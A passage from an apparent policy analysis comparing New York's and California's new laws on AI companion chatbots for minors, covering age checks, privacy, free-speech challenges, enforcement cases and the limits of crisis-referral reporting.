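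Supporters can answer that a state may regulate deception and product design, and that no person chose Wren's latest line. The judge in Megan Garcia's case left open whether chatbot output is speech. California's defaults on time, memory and notifications should be easier to defend than its list of things a chatbot must not tell a child, because the defaults apply whatever the conversation is about. JCOTS likewise advises Virginia to target design features instead of content. Under both new laws, if a court strikes down one part, the rest can survive, so a successful challenge to New York's ban on opinions need not end its ban on encouraging self-harm.

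New York requires companies to offer more than one way to check age, and at least one must avoid government identity documents or keep the user anonymous to the company. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must also delete the age data after the check. These privacy protections are useful, though an adult still has to prove their age before chatting with a character like Wren.

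California lets companies avoid checking each user's age if they give every user the protections for children. This might work for a homework assistant, but a role-play platform whose adult users average two hours a day would have to stop many of them in the middle of a story. The app-store signal is less intrusive, but it is only as accurate as the age recorded on the device.

Adam's Law also reduces children's privacy in a way unrelated to age checks. It forbids a company to delete a child's account while the company holds a record of the child's serious self-harm, so a child who has recovered can't erase what they wrote at their worst moment. The rule helps families and investigators find out what happened, but the law could have let the child close the account while the company kept only the relevant messages under seal.

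Companies also complain about conflicting state rules, but they can manage most of the differences by following the stricter rule. If New York forbids a chatbot to use something personal a minor told it the week before, and California lets a parent allow it, a company can obey both laws by leaving the feature off in both states. That is expensive and removes a choice California meant parents to have.

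The rules on age checks are harder to reconcile. California directs companies towards a signal from the device or app store, while New York doesn't accept an adult's own statement of their age. If the signal comes from a birthdate the user typed, a company may need a second check for anyone in New York. S 9051 applies according to where the user is, so a teenager from New Jersey could lose access to Captain Wren on a school trip to Manhattan and regain it on the way home. A single federal law would solve this, but it could also replace the stronger state rules with weaker ones.

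### Enforcement so far

The prominent American cases against chatbot companies mostly rely on older laws. Eight states sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection law, and Kentucky also sued Character.AI without a statute like New York's. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million in 2025, partly because the app had no effective age checks. In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator demanded answers from four companion companies, including Character.AI and Chai. General laws can therefore apply to these products, but regulators have to show that the harm falls under a law written for something else.

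JCOTS describes the available policies as untested, and the first figures under California's law may reveal little about whether they work. From July 2027, companies must report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. Suppose two platforms each have 1,000 users in danger. One has a sensitive filter that refers 900 of them but also sends 10,000 referrals to people writing sad stories. The other refers 200 and sends no false alarms. The first would report 10,900 referrals and the second 200, so a reader could mistake the first for the more dangerous product. The figures would be more useful if companies also had to test how many real crises their filters missed.

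From January to June 2027, New York's ban will apply but most of California's new protections will not yet, so researchers could compare teenagers' use of character chat in the two states. The comparison will fail if companies adopt New York's rules nationwide, because New York's law would then affect minors across the country, including those in California.
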